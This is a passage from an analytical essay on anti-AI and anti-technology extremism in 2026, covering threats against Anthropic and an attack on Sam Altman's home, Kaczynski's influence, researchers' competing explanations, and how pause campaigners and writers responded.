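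Threats also reached Anthropic. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into the company's lobby behind an employee on April 15, showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it, and said the executive was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and police made no arrest. Another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff.

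| Attack or alleged plot | Grievance | Reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey Institute, Mexico, August 2011 | Nanotechnology | Kaczynski |
| Killing of Brian Thompson, New York, December 2024 | Health insurance | Kaczynski, among others |
| Shots at Ron Gibson's house, Indianapolis, April 2026 | Data centers | Unknown |
| Attack on Sam Altman's home, San Francisco, April 2026 | Extinction from AI | Fear of extinction; Mangione |
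| Alleged plot in Rome, April 2026 | Technology in general | Kaczynski |
| Mosque shooting, San Diego, May 2026 | Mainly hatred of Muslims | Ecofascism; the Christchurch killer |

Of the 2026 cases in this list, only the Rome case involves an accusation that mentions Kaczynski. According to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*, police arrested an Italian who promoted a return to nature on Instagram. They accused him of planning attacks inspired by the Unabomber. The San Diego killers called themselves ecofascists, people who combine racism with a wish to defend nature by force. They also complained about low-quality AI content in their manifesto.

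If Moreno-Gama had a model, it was Luigi Mangione, and any influence from Kaczynski was second-hand. The Wall Street Journal reported that Moreno-Gama had called online for "Luigi-ing" technology executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had also posted on an anti-AI group's chat server as "Butlerian Jihadist". The name comes from a crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and many readers take it as a nod to Samuel Butler.

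### What researchers on extremism have found

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, found hostility to technology in three violent movements: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and ecofascists. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Jordyn Abrams, explains that these movements want to destroy technology for different reasons, but all see it as a "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another, so that all of it must be destroyed. Abrams separates people who aim only to destroy technology, or one kind of it, from extremists who use hostility to technology to serve another cause. Breivik was not hostile to technology, so he fits neither description well.

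The shared belief that no part of technology can be given up or kept without the rest also divides most of these people from advocates of restraint. Someone who believes this sees no point in a treaty on one part. Like Joy, campaigners for a pause in AI think that people can give up one part and keep the rest.

Moreno-Gama doesn't fit this reassuring division. As far as the reports show, he feared one technology, and for the same reason as the campaigners. Before the attack he told journalists making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". For critics who want to argue that the fear of extinction can turn someone violent, his case is stronger evidence than anything to do with Kaczynski. But it is a single case, and thousands of people share the fear.

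Abrams cites a survey that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association can't show which came first. People who already distrust governments and companies may both fear technology and approve of violence. Saying in a survey that violence is justified is also very different from committing it.

Most of the published commentary on these attacks comes from a handful of people. Abrams wrote three of the articles discussed here, and these researchers speak at the same events and to the same newspapers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though they know the cases better than anyone else writing about them.

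Lubrano thinks Kaczynski's influence is growing. At an event in Washington in July, reported in The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), he compared Kaczynski's place in this movement to Marx's in communism. He said that young people who know little about the bombings share Kaczynski's quotations on social media, and that Kaczynski is more popular now than when he was committing his crimes. Sagar gives an example from November 2026. After Anthropic's model Claude had, in Sagar's words, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, people shared a letter in which Kaczynski predicted that AI would end mathematics as a human pursuit.

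### Whether talk of inevitability feeds the violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, partly blames the AI industry's marketing. At the same event he said that "AI evangelism", the message that AI will change everything whether people like it or not, makes vulnerable people desperate. Someone who expects to lose his job and hears that nobody can prevent it may conclude that voting and protesting are pointless.

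This explanation has some logic. Kaczynski's case for revolution depends on the claim that nobody can steer technology, and an executive who says that AI is unstoppable is making the same claim. Joe Allen noticed that Kurzweil, Kelly and Kaczynski all thought technology's advance was inevitable and disagreed only about whether to celebrate it. Allen, who sympathized with Kaczynski, rejected that view. So did the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argued in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that the industry had persuaded itself and much of Washington that people could not stop it from replacing human workers, and that this was true only as long as people believed it.

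If people turn to violence because they believe the technology is inevitable, a working campaign for restraint should reduce violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do. Nobody has tested this. Veilleux-Lepage described a plausible way people could become violent, but showing that this happens would require comparing those who became violent with the far larger number who heard the same message and didn't.

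Abrams worries instead that apocalyptic language raises people's tolerance for extreme action. Her examples include warnings from Altman and Musk, and a call by Anthropic to slow development so that humans don't lose control. Moreno-Gama's statements fit her account better than Veilleux-Lepage's, because he feared extinction, not unemployment. But her remedy is harder to apply. A company that believes its product could kill people should say so, and Abrams agrees that openness about risks is healthy. She wants companies to back up their warnings with careful development, but doubts they can be careful while competing. If she is right, toning down the warnings would calm the public but not make it safer.

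Under both explanations, AI companies bear some of the responsibility. This makes it awkward to use the attacks against campaigners, because the most widely heard predictions of upheaval and disaster have come from the executives the attackers threatened.

### How campaigners responded

Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all other violence and intimidation. Another group, Stop AI, denied any involvement and said it "seeks to protect human life". The Dossier accepts that these statements sound sincere but says they leave the logical problem unsolved. This is fair in that a condemnation is not an argument, but a group that says violence is contrary to everything it stands for has made clear that its moral framework is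 not the one The Dossier assumed.

The applause for the attack came mostly from people who did not follow AI closely. Transformer found that those who did were quick to condemn it, while other users on Reddit and Instagram joked about the attacker's skill and offered to pay his bail. It compared these users to the admirers who had made a folk hero of Mangione. This counts against the idea that arguments about extinction made the violence popular, since the people cheering had never taken an interest in those arguments.

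Transformer concluded that the movement needed many more ordinary members. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men with signs full of in-jokes. A small movement has less influence over legislators, and one violent hanger-on can more easily come to represent it.

### Disclaimers

Writers who cite Kaczynski still nearly always distance themselves from his crimes. Joy followed "I am no apologist for Kaczynski" with a condemnation of the bombings and a mention of his injured friend. Few later disclaimers are as full:

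- Kelly wrote that he was "utterly dismayed" to find such an astute analysis of technology in the work of a mass murderer, and then asked, "What to do?"
- Feral House stated that it had not published Kaczynski's book to justify his crimes, and then claimed that the book contained much legitimate thought.
- Allen remarked that it "should go without saying" that agreeing with Kaczynski's argument was no endorsement of terrorism. He had opened his obituary with "Uncle Ted is dead" and closed it with "R.I.P. Uncle Ted".
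- In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen supplied a disclaimer on someone else's behalf, stressing that David Skrbina, Kaczynski's most sympathetic academic reader, did not endorse the violence.

David Skrbina phrased the disclaimer as a question in his 2010 introduction to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*. According to notes on the introduction, he asked "Do we dignify Kaczynski unduly?" and answered that people should discuss ideas freely, especially those that challenge the modern worldview and even offer "a kind of salvation", which goes much further than Joy would have gone.

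Most readers would guess that a writer who quotes Kaczynski condemns murder, so a disclaimer saying so adds little. It would be more useful for the writer to say which of Kaczynski's claims they accept, as Moen and Kurzweil did. People who share Kaczynski's lines as jokes generally attach no disclaimer, and they may be introducing him to more readers than Joy did.

### Whether the comparison has changed what advocates say

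Advocates of restraint show little sign of having softened their demands to escape the comparison. Joy still stood by his essay in 2003. Lovely once recommended that governments build the means to pause AI, and by August 2026 he wanted to stop the industry's attempt to replace human workers altogether. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, signs off his newsletter with "hammers up", a cheerful reference to machine-breaking. Some advocates have adopted the word "Luddite", a label Joy refused, but those quoted here have not adopted the Unabomber in the same way.

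Writers who argue for limiting technology may still avoid citing Kaczynski. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't cite him, but it doesn't cite Butler or Wiener either, so embarrassment is not the most likely explanation. Writers with respectable recent sources don't need a notorious one. It is hard to measure how much the association has discouraged such arguments, because omissions can have other causes and a person who kept quiet for fear of being called a Unabomber would leave no record of it.

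The attacks themselves have had clearer effects. Campaign groups now have to issue condemnations and answer for people who post on their servers. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives are reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products.

Other consequences affect people who have done nothing violent. Abrams wrote in June 2026 that American law enforcement had begun to monitor local opposition to data centers as a possible threat to national security. In September, Merchant passed on a report in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an AI system to track activists opposed to it. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both warned against treating organized opposition to data centers, or calls for regulation, as extremism. Veilleux-Lepage added that technology executives too often described regulation as a concession to extremists. Officials who accept that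 description have a reason to reject rules they might otherwise have judged on their merits, and to send police to local meetings on matters such as a town's water supply.
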